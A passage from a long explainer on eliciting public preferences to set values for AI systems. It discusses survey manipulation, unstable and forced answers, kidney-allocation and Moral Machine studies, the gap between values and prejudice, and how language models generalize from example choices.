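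Some researchers ask what the average person would choose, on the theory that respondents feel no need to make a stranger look good. This usually produces lower stated payments, perhaps because respondents answer more honestly, or perhaps just because they have a low opinion of others. Asking about changes to a real decision seems more promising. Chiu and Guevara asked commuters about changes to journeys they had actually made, and the resulting value of time was statistically indistinguishable from the value implied by real journeys. A hospital could similarly ask its doctors how their past decisions would have changed if the patient had been ten years older.

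### When the answers steer an AI

When people's answers have consequences, they have a reason to be careful but also a reason to lie. If a hospital announces that a survey will determine its kidney algorithm, patients can benefit from exaggerating how much their own characteristics should count. Similarly, a political group that wants a chatbot to favour one side of an argument can do more by giving every response on that side the top rating than by rating each one honestly.

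Forced choices don't let people state how strongly they feel, but people can still exaggerate by answering more consistently. Suppose each of 100 people would honestly choose patient A 60% of the time. If ten of them instead choose A every time, A's share rises from 60% to 64%. The log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.58, so a tenth of the respondents have raised the estimated strength of the preference by about 40%.

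Voting has the same problem. In the earlier example with 23 voters, C won the Borda count by one point. If two of the four voters who ranked A first, B second and C last had falsely put B first, B would have won, and those voters prefer B to C.

Meginnis and colleagues found that some respondents misrepresented their preferences to influence a survey's result. In their choice experiment, they assigned respondents a value for each option, so they could tell when an answer was untruthful. Telling people that thousands of others are taking part may discourage this, because a single answer then has little effect. But it may also make people feel that their answers don't matter, which removes the reason to think carefully.

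A single yes-or-no question can avoid the conflict. According to Lewis, Richardson and Schuhmann (2025), economists consider such a question incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is the best strategy, if everybody would have to pay and the survey could affect the decision. Somebody who wants the proposal would only make it less likely by saying no. But each person's single answer shows only whether they would accept the proposal at one price, so the estimates are imprecise. A survey with many questions and options provides more information but also more opportunities to manipulate the outcome.

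Another approach is to pay people in a way that makes lying unprofitable. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an electricity grid whose operator needs households to change when they use power. Households may not be able to put a price on the inconvenience, so the operator asks them to choose one schedule from each pair and estimates their costs with the logit model. The operator then selects the cheapest plan and calculates payments with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves method, which economists developed for auctions.

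Suppose a grid operator needs one of three households to delay its heating, and the delay would cost them $3, $5 and $8 respectively. The operator selects the household with the $3 cost and pays it $5, which is the cost the next household would have borne in its place. If the selected household had claimed a cost of $4, it would still have received $5. If it had claimed $6, the operator would have selected the $5 household instead, and the first household would have lost its $2 profit. The payment depends on the other households' costs, so a household can't raise it by exaggerating its own.

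Landolt and colleagues prove that honesty is approximately the best strategy when the grid has to estimate costs from choices. With high probability, the most a household can gain by lying shrinks as the number of questions grows, at the same rate as a standard error. The proof assumes that people's costs can be expressed in money, that these costs are weighted sums of known features, and that the amount of noise in each person's answers is known. If a household's answers were noisier than assumed, the household would seem to mind delays less than it does, and the grid would select it too often.

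These assumptions are reasonable for laundry and heating but much less reasonable for kidney transplants. The amount a patient would pay for a transplant depends on their wealth as well as their need. Members of the public who give their views on strangers lose nothing themselves that a payment could compensate. The auction method protects against individuals who lie, but not necessarily against groups who coordinate their answers.

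The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, scores survey answers without requiring the researcher to know anybody's costs. Each person gives an opinion and predicts how many others share it, and opinions that are more common than people predicted earn a higher score. If respondents predict on average that 30% of people would give heavy drinkers lower priority, but 40% say they would, that answer earns a bonus. The method assumes that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who would give drinkers lower priority therefore tends to expect more agreement than other people predict, and so expects the honest answer to score well. This holds even for people who know they are in a minority, but only if others answer honestly too.

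Menapace and Raffaelli tested the method against actual purchases in a grocery store and found that it reduced hypothetical bias but didn't eliminate it. Their respondents had little reason to care how the survey turned out. People who want to change what a chatbot says about abortion may care a lot, and could easily decide that influencing its answers matters more to them than the bonus.

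## Unstable answers and forced choices

People with no reason to mislead a survey may still have no settled preference to report. Few have considered whether two children should count for more than ten years of life, and respondents to the kidney survey took only about 15 seconds per question. The logit model assumes that people already have a weight for each attribute and that their answers reveal it with some noise. If they form their views while answering, the weights may depend on how the researcher words the questions or on the day they are asked.

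### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1995, the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed much evidence that people construct many of their preferences when asked about them, instead of retrieving them from memory. Some of it came from experiments he had begun with Sarah Lichtenstein, in which people considered a safe bet, with a high chance of a small prize, and a risky bet, with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the risky one. Gamblers in a Las Vegas casino did the same with their own money.

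Trade-offs between lives and money can reverse in the same way. In a 1988 experiment, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes. One would cut annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the programme that saved more lives. Another group saw the same figures with one cost missing, and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only about 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

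The more expensive programme costs an extra $43 million and saves 70 more people, or about $614,000 per additional life saved. Most people therefore valued a life above that figure when choosing and below it when filling in an amount. One explanation is that choosing encourages people to go with the most important attribute, while filling in a number makes them think about how much of one attribute they would trade for another. A large choice experiment could measure the valuation implied by people's choices very precisely without showing that they would keep to it in any other format.

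### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known dispute over constructed preferences followed the wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989. The state commissioned a survey of what American households would pay to prevent a similar spill. The median answer was about $31, or roughly $2.8 billion nationwide. Exxon funded research by economists who doubted that such answers measured what households would pay.

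A study by William Desvousges and colleagues became central to the critics' case. They asked separate groups what they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. People offered an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The value of one bird therefore fell from four cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Critics concluded that people had hardly considered the number of birds and were expressing support for a good cause or paying for the satisfaction of giving.

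In 1993, a panel of experts chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government that careful surveys could still provide a starting point for assessing damages in court. The panel set strict conditions and said it would distrust a survey whose answers didn't respond adequately to the scale of the damage. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman rejected this qualified approval in 1994. They proposed a stricter adding-up test, in which the amount people would pay to protect one wilderness area, plus the amount they would pay to protect a second once the first was safe, should equal the amount they would pay to protect both. They argued that survey answers failed this test because the answers did not reflect economic preferences at all.

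Defenders of the method, including Michael Hanemann and Richard Carson, replied that the bird study was a poor one. Its respondents, recruited in shopping malls, were told that the three numbers of birds were much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so they could reasonably have considered all three losses small. In 1997 Carson also reviewed more than 30 other tests and reported that in most of them people paid significantly more for larger quantities. But statistical significance is a weak requirement, because with enough respondents even the difference between $80 and $88 would be significant, and it would still imply that 100 times as many birds are worth only 10% more.

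Choice experiments can hide this problem because each respondent sees several quantities. Anybody comparing a patient who would gain 10 years with one who would gain 20 can tell which gain is larger, and will probably respond to the difference even without a firm idea of what a year is worth. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Dražen Prelec found a similar pattern in 2003, which they called coherent arbitrariness. Students first considered paying an arbitrary price taken from the last digits of their social security number. Those who had considered higher prices then bid more for various products, but nearly all the students bid more for the better of two similar products.

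A researcher could test for this by showing half the respondents patients who would gain 1 to 5 years and the other half patients who would gain 10 to 50 years. If the weight per year were ten times as large in the first group, people would be responding to "more" and "less" instead of years.

### The same question ten times

A simpler check is to ask the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs in each. They repeated six pairs in every session, shuffling the patients' positions and the order of the attributes to make the pairs harder to recognise. They analysed 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, after excluding those who answered fewer than half the questions.

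In the second study, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs designed to be easy, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people never changed an answer on any of the six.

In one controversial pair, the first patient would gain 10 years, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The answers split 53–47, but individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin on all 20 occasions would give their more frequent answer about 59% of the time on average. The near-even split therefore came mostly from disagreement between people, and much less from individuals changing their answers.

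Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On that pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. The survey asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases, so they rarely noticed a slip. Answers varied most when a person's estimated weights made the two patients nearly equal.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Each session again had 60 pairs, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Each patient had eight attributes. Response instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their usual answer. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair, and was lowest when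 seven of the eight attributes favoured the same patient. People whose choices depended on more attributes gave less stable answers, as did people who took longer to decide.

Random clicking can't account for much of this. Each session included two questions in which one patient would gain no years and was certain to reject the kidney, and the researchers discarded any session in which the participant got either question wrong. Someone clicking at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of passing three sessions. The 404 people may still be unusual, since most of those who started dropped out.

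### Noise or a change of mind

The logit model predicts instability of this size. A person who chooses patient A with a probability of 0.9 will choose patient B 10% of the time, even if their weights never change. Instability of 6% corresponds to a difference in attractiveness of about 2.8, and instability of 20% to a difference of about 1.4. The model also predicts that people will change their answers most often when two patients are close in attractiveness, as both studies found.

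Drift, a change in the weights themselves, is a more serious problem because a model fitted to last week's answers would describe weights the person no longer has. Researchers can separate drift from noise by comparing repeated answers within a session and across sessions. If the probability of choosing A stays at 0.9, two answers will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), whether they are ten minutes or ten days apart. Suppose instead that the probability is 0.9 in the first week and 0.6 in the second. Two answers from the same week will disagree 18% of the time in the first week and 48% in the second, an average of 33%. Two answers from different weeks will disagree 42% of the time. Noise alone cannot produce this nine-point gap, which equals the square of the change in probability (0.3²).

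Both groups of researchers looked for drift by fitting a separate model to each session and checking how often a person's models agreed. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, a person's logistic models from different sessions predicted the same choice for 83% of all possible pairs. Models of different people agreed on 78%, but the researchers fitted those models to all of each person's sessions, and each single-session model to only about 60 answers. The single-session models therefore contain much more sampling error, which lowers their agreement and narrows the gap between the two figures.

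As a baseline, Boerstler and colleagues created artificial respondents who applied a fixed list of rules without error. Models of their sessions agreed 89% of the time. Agreement was lower for real people, which the researchers took as evidence that people change how they decide. However, agreement would also be lower for someone with fixed weights and ordinary logit noise. A fairer baseline would give the artificial respondents as much noise as real people have.

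Keswani and colleagues found that a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. This is better evidence of drift, since constant noise would not produce a trend, but the correlation was only −0.12. They also report that one group of participants increasingly changed the importance they gave to different attributes, with a correlation of 0.74 between the amount of change and the session number. That figure is much less informative than it looks because the measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow, even if the changes are all sampling error.

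The strongest evidence is that, for the 153 people whose answers and models both varied most, a model fitted to an early session made more mistakes predicting later answers as more time passed. The trend was significant in three of four comparisons. The error rate would have stayed level if people had kept the same weights and the same amount of noise. Their priorities may have changed, or they may have answered more erratically as they got bored.

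Other participants came to rely more heavily on the attribute that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they thought. Keswani and colleagues point out that an AI system should ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if people had worked out their views, but that choices alone don't reveal the reason. A researcher would have to ask people why their answers changed.

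### What careless answers cost

Some respondents don't pay attention, so their answers reflect neither priorities nor hesitation. Suppose 80% of people prefer patient A, but inattention flips a random 10% of answers. The share choosing A falls to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, and the log-odds of choosing A fall by about a quarter.

| True share choosing A | Share with 10% of answers flipped | True log-odds | Log-odds with flips | Reduction |
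|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 20% |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 25% |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 | 38% |

Careless answers shrink strong preferences more than weak ones, so unlike ordinary logit noise, they don't cancel when a researcher divides one weight by another. If one attribute produced the 95% split in the table and another the 60% split, the first would count for 7.3 times as much as the second, but the ratio estimated from the survey would be 5.6. Collecting more answers would not correct this error.

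Careless answers also increase the number of respondents needed. They shrink small weights to about 80% of their true size, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the weight. So detecting a weight of 0.2 would take about 1,225 answers instead of 784.

### Priorities that concern a whole rule

Careful and consistent answers can still leave out something people care about. Somebody who would give a kidney to a 30-year-old instead of a 70-year-old in every individual case may object to a rule under which no 70-year-old ever gets one. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, analyse such cases by assuming that a person judges rules by several priorities, each with its own weight. Saving the most years of life is separable, because the best choice in one case doesn't depend on what happens in others. Sharing kidneys fairly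 between groups is inseparable, because the best choice depends on who got the other kidneys.

An example adapted from one of theirs shows how a survey can miss an inseparable priority. A rule allocates two kidneys, each to a patient from the north or the south of a country. A respondent from the north cares mostly about equal sharing (weight 0.9) and slightly about helping her own region (weight 0.1).

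| First kidney | Second kidney | Equal sharing | Helping the north | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| North | South | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | North | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| South | South | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The survey asks her only who should get the first kidney. To share equally, she would send it to whichever region won't get the second, but she doesn't know which region that will be. Equal sharing therefore gives her no reason to choose either region, and she picks the north because she slightly prefers her own region. She answers the question about the second kidney the same way. A researcher would conclude that she wants both kidneys to go north, and would choose a rule that she scores at 0.10 instead of one she scores at 0.95.

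Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels exactly in this way, no number of case-by-case comparisons can reveal its weight, even if the researcher suspects it exists. If the cancellation is only partial, the survey can exaggerate a preference. Suppose somebody wants 55% of kidneys to go north. Sending none north would miss that target by 55 points, and sending all of them would miss it by 45. The first error is slightly worse, so this person also answers "north" both times, and a learning system that takes the answers at face value sends every kidney north.

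The proof assumes that respondents treat all the possible decisions in other cases symmetrically, but real people may have some idea of how those cases are usually decided. If they believe hospitals already neglect the south, their wish for equal sharing will affect their answers, but the researcher won't know about that belief. Two people with the same values could then answer differently, or one person could appear inconsistent after reading a news story about transplants.

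Researchers can reduce the problem by putting the missing context into the question, for example by stating that nine of the last ten kidneys went north. They can also describe the overall results of two rules and ask which is better. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words, turning each description into a formula, and using comparisons only to estimate the weights. They have not tried this with real respondents, who may find it hard to judge whether a formula captures what they meant by fairness.

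### What a forced answer hides

Standard choice models use only the difference in attractiveness between two options, so they cannot distinguish a dilemma from a trivial choice. Suppose years of life favour patient A by 0.45 and dependent children favour patient B by 0.35. The difference is only 0.10, but both patients have strong claims. In another pair, A would gain slightly more years, worth 0.10, and the patients are otherwise identical. The difference is again 0.10, so the logit model predicts the same split of answers for both pairs. Flanigan and Si instead keep the considerations on each side separate.

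In their model, a person is indifferent if the considerations on both sides add up to less than some threshold. A person is conflicted if the total is above that threshold but the difference between the sides is less than a set fraction of the total. With both thresholds at 0.25, the second pair leaves the person indifferent, because the total is only 0.10. The first pair leaves them conflicted, because the total is 0.80 and the difference is less than a quarter of that, or 0.20. A forced choice records "A" or "B" in either case.

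There is some evidence that people feel such conflict. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study in which 20 people explained their choices between kidney patients. They found signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, in 18 of the 20 interviews. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But each person discussed only three pairs, and the interviewers expected all three to be difficult. One pair required a direct trade-off between two attributes that the participant had just called relevant. The interviews show that people hesitate over hard cases, but not how often they would hesitate in an ordinary survey.

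McElfresh and colleagues, in *Indecision Modeling* (2020), gave 150 people the option of not deciding in 40 random comparisons between kidney patients. All but 26 used it at least once. The researchers then fitted several models of why people might be undecided. In one, people can't decide when two patients seem almost equally deserving; in others, when both seem undeserving or both seem deserving. Researchers who treat every undecided answer as a tie assume the first explanation, and could wrongly conclude that two patients are equal when respondents didn't want to reject either.

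Language models are a poor substitute for people here. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave much more uniform answers than people did when they had to choose between kidney patients. Each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times, and between 0.2% and 6.2% of a model's answers went against its own usual choice. Among human respondents, 17.3% of answers went against the majority. The models also rarely chose a coin toss when it was available. After training on a small number of human decisions, they expressed more indecision but still did not fully match the human pattern.

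### Letting people say they can't decide

Flanigan and Si used simulations to estimate how much forced answers matter. Each simulated person had weights on five attributes. The computer learned these weights through adaptive questioning, then used them to choose one of five patients. Simulated people answered according to the logit model when they had a clear preference, and used one of the shortcuts in the table when they were indifferent or conflicted. The losses are shares of the range between the best and worst available choices, averaged over 40 sets of weights.

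| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important decisive attribute | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the patient most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small because most decisions don't depend on the exact weights. The worst cases are more worrying for a hospital, which has to justify each decision to the patient who loses. The shortcuts distort the weights in different ways. Choosing by the most important attribute makes it look even more important, while choosing patients similar to oneself shifts the weights towards the respondent's own characteristics. Older respondents who favour older patients only when torn would therefore seem to favour them in general.

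In a second set of simulations, people could say they were undecided. One such answer can be very informative. Suppose somebody can't decide between ten more years for A and two more children for B. If they are conflicted, and people are conflicted when the two sides differ by less than a quarter of their total, a child must count for between 3 and 8.3 years. A forced answer of "A" would suggest only that a child probably counts for less than five years.

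With moderate thresholds, the computer needed about 25 questions to bring the error in the weights below 0.05, on a scale where the maximum is 2. After 100 questions, the error was 0.014, compared with 0.16 for forced answers that followed the logit model perfectly. Discarding undecided answers gave the largest error, 0.34, because the remaining answers were no longer a fair sample. Asking people whether they were indifferent or conflicted added almost nothing, so a single "I can't decide" button would be enough. The computer learned faster from forced answers only when the thresholds were so high that people were undecided about nearly everything.

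These gains depend on people using the button honestly. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real respondents might press it to avoid thinking, and that the benefit could be smaller if the computer didn't choose the questions adaptively. The simulation also produced indecision using the same model the computer used to interpret it, although the computer could learn the thresholds along the way with little loss of speed. Even so, the option is easy to offer, and the 1993 panel on environmental surveys had already recommended letting respondents give no answer to the main question.

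### Choosing questions people can answer

Efficient designs often favour close trade-offs because evenly split questions are the most informative, other things being equal. But Boerstler and colleagues observe that people also answer these questions least consistently. The logit model allows for some inconsistency on close choices, but it assumes that the noise is the same size on easy and hard questions. If the noise is twice as large on an evenly split question, each answer gives only a quarter as much information, which is no more than an answer to a question with the usual noise and a 93–7 split.

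Researchers can give up a little theoretical efficiency to avoid this. A question with a predicted 75–25 split still provides three quarters as much information as an even one, and fewer people should find it hard to decide. Researchers can also look for questions on which people disagree with each other but each person answers consistently, like the pair in Boerstler and colleagues' study that split 53–47 although people usually stuck to their answers. To find such questions, they have to repeat some of them. Keswani and colleagues used 12 of the 60 questions in each session for this, leaving a fifth fewer for estimating the weights.

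## From estimated preferences to values an AI should follow

Suppose a researcher has dealt with all these problems and knows that the public gives a year of life a weight of 0.10 and a dependent child a weight of 0.30. A hospital that programs those weights into its kidney algorithm still relies on an argument with five premises:

1. Respondents have preferences about the cases in the survey.
2. The statistical model recovers those preferences from their answers.
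3. The preferences express values, and not mere taste or prejudice.
4. The values of this population give an AI system a reason to act on them.
5. The values carry over to cases that the survey did not include.

The first premise is reasonable where people give the same answer from week to week, and doubtful where their answers depend on the wording or the day. The second is roughly true if the sample represents the target population, people would choose the same way with real patients, and the model allows for disagreement. These two premises establish only what people would choose, so the hospital needs the other three to conclude anything about what its algorithm should do.

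### Values, tastes and prejudices

A preference only ranks one option above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that a person could rank an option higher because they tend to choose it, like it more, or judge it better all things considered. The wording of a question affects which of these a survey measures. In one of their examples, most users say they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but much weaker evidence of what they would think a chatbot should do after considering the law and the effect on writers.

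People can also have different reasons for the same ranking. One respondent may give a kidney to a 30-year-old over a 70-year-old because the younger patient would live longer with it, another because he finds young people more appealing, and another because she considers old people a burden. A hospital could defend only the first reason to the older patient, but all three answers have the same effect on the estimated weight.

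The Moral Machine's self-selected visitors favoured younger people over older ones by about 75 to 25, and executives over homeless people. A year before those results came out, the German report *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) had set out 20 rules for automated cars. The transport minister had appointed the commission's 14 members, who included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, and a bishop. Their rules agree with some of the visitors' preferences and forbid cars from acting on others.

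| Moral Machine visitors favoured | The German commission's rules |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | Cars must accept harm to animals if this prevents injury to people |
| More lives over fewer | General programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but nobody may offset victims against one another |
| Pedestrians over passengers | People who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |
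| The young over the old | Forbidden |
| Executives over homeless people | Forbidden by implication, since the rule bans all distinctions by personal features, although its examples are age, gender, and physical or mental constitution |

The commission debated at length whether cars could take the number of victims into account. Germany's Constitutional Court had ruled that the state may not shoot down a hijacked aircraft, even to save more people. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview from the Technical University of Munich, a commission member explains that the passengers in the aircraft are identifiable people, whereas a programmer who reduces casualties in general doesn't know who the victims will be and doesn't classify them beforehand.

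A rule that favours the young doesn't single out identifiable people either, and everybody who lives long enough is first young and then old. The ban on using age therefore needs a further principle, for example that every life has an equal claim to protection. Someone who thinks that everybody should have a chance to reach old age could reasonably reject that principle. The commission's ban shows that a large majority can hold a preference that a careful ethical review rules out, though it doesn't prove that the Moral Machine's visitors were prejudiced.

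One way to distinguish a value from a prejudice is to ask whether people endorse the preference when they think about it. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) takes this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want. When Moral Machine visitors used sliders instead of forced choices, most still favoured the young, but many no longer favoured executives. By this test, the preference for the young looks like a value and the preference for executives looks like a prejudice.

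However, people can endorse a prejudice. If nearly everyone in a society sincerely believed that men's lives matter more than women's, that belief would easily pass the test. To reject it, a designer has to rely on a moral judgment that does not come from the survey.

A better survey can still help separate the possible reasons. The kidney survey described patients' ages but not how many years of life they would gain. Suppose respondents assumed that the 30-year-old would gain 15 more years than the 70-year-old, and each year has a weight of 0.10. Those years would account for 1.5 of the 2.4 difference in log score between the two ages. The remaining 0.9 would reflect age itself, or something else that people associate with it. A researcher could check this by asking about patients of different ages who would gain the same number of years. The hospital could then count the years gained and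 ignore the rest, but it would have to decide for itself that years gained are a legitimate reason and age is not.

### From "people prefer" to "the AI should"

Even when a preference expresses a genuine value, that people hold it is only a fact about them. David Hume argued that facts alone can't establish what ought to be, so the hospital also needs a principle that connects what people prefer to what ought to be done.

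Economists often assume that people are better off when they get what they prefer. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes the familiar objections that people can prefer something because they are misinformed, and that they can adapt their preferences to bad circumstances. For example, older patients who have learned not to expect a transplant might say in a survey that the young should come first. The assumption also has little to do with the kidney survey, because most respondents will be equally well off whichever stranger gets the organ.

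A democratic principle fits better. Members of the public have a stake in the transplant system, so they have a claim to influence the rule even if their judgment is no better than a committee's. On this view, the survey gives the algorithm legitimacy, and the hospital doesn't have to show that the public is right.

But democracies do more than add up preferences. Voters hear arguments before they decide and can later vote out the people who carried out their wishes, and courts protect minorities from some of what a majority may want. A survey respondent has usually heard no arguments and can't reverse the result. The conflict over age also shows that a survey isn't the only source of democratic authority. The law firm Bird & Bird reports in *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* that the government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the commission's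 rules. A carmaker that followed the Moral Machine instead would be putting the choices of self-selected website visitors above the policy of an accountable government.

The democratic argument also doesn't require counting everyone's answer equally on every question. If most labellers don't notice that an image is demeaning to a minority, an AI system trained on an equal vote won't learn to detect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could choose labellers from the people whom such content harms most, who also tend to know more about its effects. They also suggest that developers might give copyright holders a veto on questions of copying.

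### Standards instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that follows only the preferences can miss what matters to them. Sometimes people's reasons don't produce a preference. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom may be unable to rank the two, yet not consider them equally good. A choice experiment would still record an answer, and a model fitted to that answer would place political freedom and material security on a single scale.

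Preferences also change, and not always because people learn something. A patient who once valued a long life above all may come to care more about avoiding further treatment, and neither preference is necessarily a mistake. An AI system meant to follow the patient's preferences then needs some other standard to choose between them. It must also avoid steering the patient towards whichever preference is easier to satisfy.

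Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that each system should meet standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should meet the standard of a good assistant, which in their view means admitting uncertainty about what the user wants, leaving hard choices to the user, respecting the user's values as they develop, and refusing to harm others.

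They argue that chatbot companies already do something like this, although the companies describe it as following preferences. Labellers usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would enjoy it. The system then learns a standard from their comparisons, much as a trainee might learn what counts as a good diagnosis from an experienced doctor's verdicts.

Standards of this kind help explain why the same feature can be relevant for one system and off limits for another. A transplant service has to consider how much each patient would benefit, so it has a good reason to estimate how long they will live. A self-driving car's job is to get people to their destination without hurting anybody, and it has no comparable reason to estimate how long a pedestrian will live. A system that learned only that people favour the young would miss this difference.

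But a standard often leaves open the trade-offs that choice experiments measure. Doctors and patients might agree that an algorithm should be fair and do as much good as possible, but still disagree about whether five more years of life justify passing over someone who has waited three years longer. A hospital has to use some figure, or leave each case to a doctor who will weigh the two without stating a figure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single learned score can be appropriate in narrow settings where people are willing to trade their values off against each other, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, but they are more doubtful where there are sharp moral dilemmas. Kidney allocation is a narrow task that involves such dilemmas, so their argument doesn't clearly support or rule out using survey weights for it.

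Negotiation can also fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people will probably find it easier to agree on norms than on one scale for comparing everybody's preferences. Where nobody has negotiated, they suggest using norms that people would have agreed to. Somebody then has to predict what those norms would be, and surveys are one of the few sources of evidence. So although the proposal gives surveys a smaller role, it would be hard to carry out without them. The developer also has to decide who would take part in the imagined negotiation, which again raises the problem of the target population.

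### Cases that nobody asked about

An AI system will face cases that the survey didn't cover. In the kidney survey, the gap of 2.4 between patients aged 30 and 70 works out to 0.06 per year of age. If the hospital applies that rate to younger patients, a 10-year-old scores 1.2 more than a 30-year-old, although no respondent considered a child. Some respondents might give children much higher priority than this, and others might treat everybody under 40 alike.

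The reasons behind an answer matter even more in a new case. Respondents gave lower priority to heavy drinkers, perhaps because they expected the transplant to fail or because they blamed the patients for their illness. Both explanations fit the survey equally well. Suppose a patient drank heavily for years but stopped long ago, and doctors expect the new kidney to last as long as anyone else's. A respondent who worried about failure would not give this patient lower priority, but one who blamed drinkers might. The estimated weight on drinking doesn't show which respondent the algorithm should follow.

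Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded that programmers can't readily turn judgments about particular dilemmas into general rules written in advance. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later examine the circumstances and decide that the driver was not culpable. Survey answers fall somewhere between such a verdict and a general rule, because respondents judge a specific case but know very little about its circumstances.

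Ashkinaze and colleagues tested whether language models learn a value or only a surface feature that happens to accompany it. In one of their examples, a healthcare assistant observes that a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options. By coincidence, all these doctors practise family medicine. An assistant that has learned that the patient values explanations will recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that has learned only the surface pattern will keep recommending family doctors.

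The benchmark creates such coincidences deliberately. It uses 11 values, including justice, avoiding harm and tradition, and 20 surface features, such as formal or informal language. In each test, a model first reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. The user might always prefer a formal AI agent that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The model then has to predict a choice with the pairing reversed, between an informal agent that avoids harm and a formal one that promotes justice. Predicting that the user will choose the agent that avoids harm counts as following the value.

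The logit formula shows why the examples can't determine the answer. Suppose avoiding harm has one weight and formality another. The preferred agent is ahead on both in every example, so the examples reveal only the sum of the two weights. If that sum is 3, the formula gives each of the user's choices a probability of 95%. The answer to the reversed question depends on the difference between the weights. If avoiding harm has a weight of 3 and formality 0, the user will choose avoiding harm over formality 95% of the time. If each has a weight of 1.5, that falls to 50%, and if formality has the whole weight, it falls to 5%. So the model has to rely on its own assumptions about what people are likely to care about.

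Across nine models, predictions followed the deeper value 30% of the time and the surface feature 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and explicitly telling them to follow that value.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Told to follow the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
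| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |

The number of examples made almost no difference, as expected from the formula. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Reasoning lowered the scores, apparently because the models' explanations often focused on the surface features. Results also varied between values, from well below 30% for some to 51% for tradition.

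A low score isn't always an error, because somebody who chooses the formal agent 40 times may like formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the choice that follows the value isn't always reasonable, and they describe their perfect coincidences as a worst case. They also checked their material with people, who picked the expected option 91% of the time when told which value the user preferred. But that is easier than working out the value from examples, so the study doesn't show how well people would do the models' task. The models were also accurate when the researchers told them which values the options represented, which suggests that the difficulty lies in inferring the value from the choices.

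The nine models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. The benchmark also tests what models infer from examples in a prompt, which may differ from what they learn when a company trains them on many comparisons. Still, the result shows why we shouldn't assume that a system that predicts people's choices has learned their reasons. Choice experiments avoid such coincidences by varying features separately, but this works only for features the researcher thought to vary.

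### Wanting something and choosing badly

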